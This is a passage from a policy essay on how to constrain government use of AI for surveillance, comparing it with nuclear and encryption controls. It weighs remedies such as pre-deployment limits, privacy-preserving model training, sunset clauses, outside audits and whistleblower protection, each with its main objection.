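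Older technologies give mixed evidence on how much time there is for correction. Vermeer's RAND study compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Governments controlled nuclear weapons fairly well because bombs need materials that inspectors can count. They failed with encryption because anyone could copy the software. Vermeer expects advanced AI to resemble nuclear technology if it continues to need scarce hardware, and warns governments against copying the encryption controls if it does not. The study also cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change while it is new and nobody can yet see the harm, but expensive to change by the time the harm is plain.

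Vermeer, however, asks how governments can control a technology, while surveillance raises the question of how citizens can control a government that has it. Easy copying then helps the government instead. Free encryption software helped citizens escape government control, but an agency that can download a capable AI model can get around any company that might refuse to sell it one.

### Five remedies and the main objection to each

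The Collingridge dilemma is the usual reason for setting limits before deployment. Vermeer's best example is from the early 1970s, when biologists worried about the safety of combining DNA from different organisms. They voluntarily stopped certain experiments, agreed on rules at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, and then resumed. Academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed the pause. The objection is that rules written this early rest on guesses about both harms and benefits. Asilomar also dealt with a narrow risk in a small field whose members mostly agreed. Even some signatories of a 2023 call to pause AI development ignored it. Limits on who may build AI could also increase surveillance by requiring a government to monitor how people use computers.

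Officials cannot abuse a surveillance capability that a system does not have. Barez and colleagues want AI researchers to work on such technical limits, for example by training models on personal data in ways that provably hide each individual. They concede that this makes models less accurate. Governments also remain free to choose another design, and the paper notes that encryption does not stop a state from making people install cameras. When Britain could not read iCloud data that Apple had encrypted, it ordered Apple to keep the data readable.

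Automatic expiry has the most evidence behind it. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that an end date would almost certainly have narrowed Congress's 2001 authorisation of force against terrorists, and that the repeated votes on Section 702 show how deadlines improve debate. Deadlines can also force a decision. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets* describes how the Senate passed the USA FREEDOM Act in 2015 only after ten days of filibusters and failed votes had let the old powers expire. The article also argues that repeated short extensions waste Congress's time.

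The main objection, made by Berman (2013) in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, is that an end date persuades doubtful legislators to vote for a law they would otherwise resist, and the review it promises rarely changes anything. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses*, cite earlier research suggesting that bills with sunset clauses are more likely to pass. That correlation doesn't show that the clauses win votes, since sponsors may add them to bills that already have support. British examples support Berman's point about reviews. According to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, four members of the House of Lords, including the minister, spoke in 2003 on renewing the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. In 2016 a committee of MPs spent 32 minutes on renewing restrictions on suspects for five more years. One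 MP said members had heard nothing about how well the measures had worked. Kysar (2011) likewise doubts that temporary laws give legislators better information.

It also matters who decides on renewal. American national emergencies expire after a year unless the president renews them, so the person who holds the power decides whether to keep it. Congress votes on renewing Section 702, which is part of the reason it could lapse in 2026.

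Outside audits would give legislators the information they lack when surveillance laws come up for renewal. Barez and colleagues propose cryptographic logs that would let journalists and campaigners check compliance themselves, but say current methods are fragile. The main objection is that the government can remove the auditors. Lawfare reports that in the first weeks of his second term, Trump fired 17 inspectors general and the White House removed most members of the privacy oversight board. An auditor can outlast a hostile president only if someone else appoints and pays them.

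Protected disclosure, which would shield employees who report abuses, suits secret programmes because insiders are often the only people who know about them. But an employee who reports to an office that the president controls is relying on the president. Trump fired the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, according to a New York Times analysis quoted in Drezner's *Sometimes Constitutional Law is Naive*. That office's protections had never covered the intelligence agencies. Automation would weaken the remedy further, since a law that protects witnesses is of little use when software does the work and few people see it.
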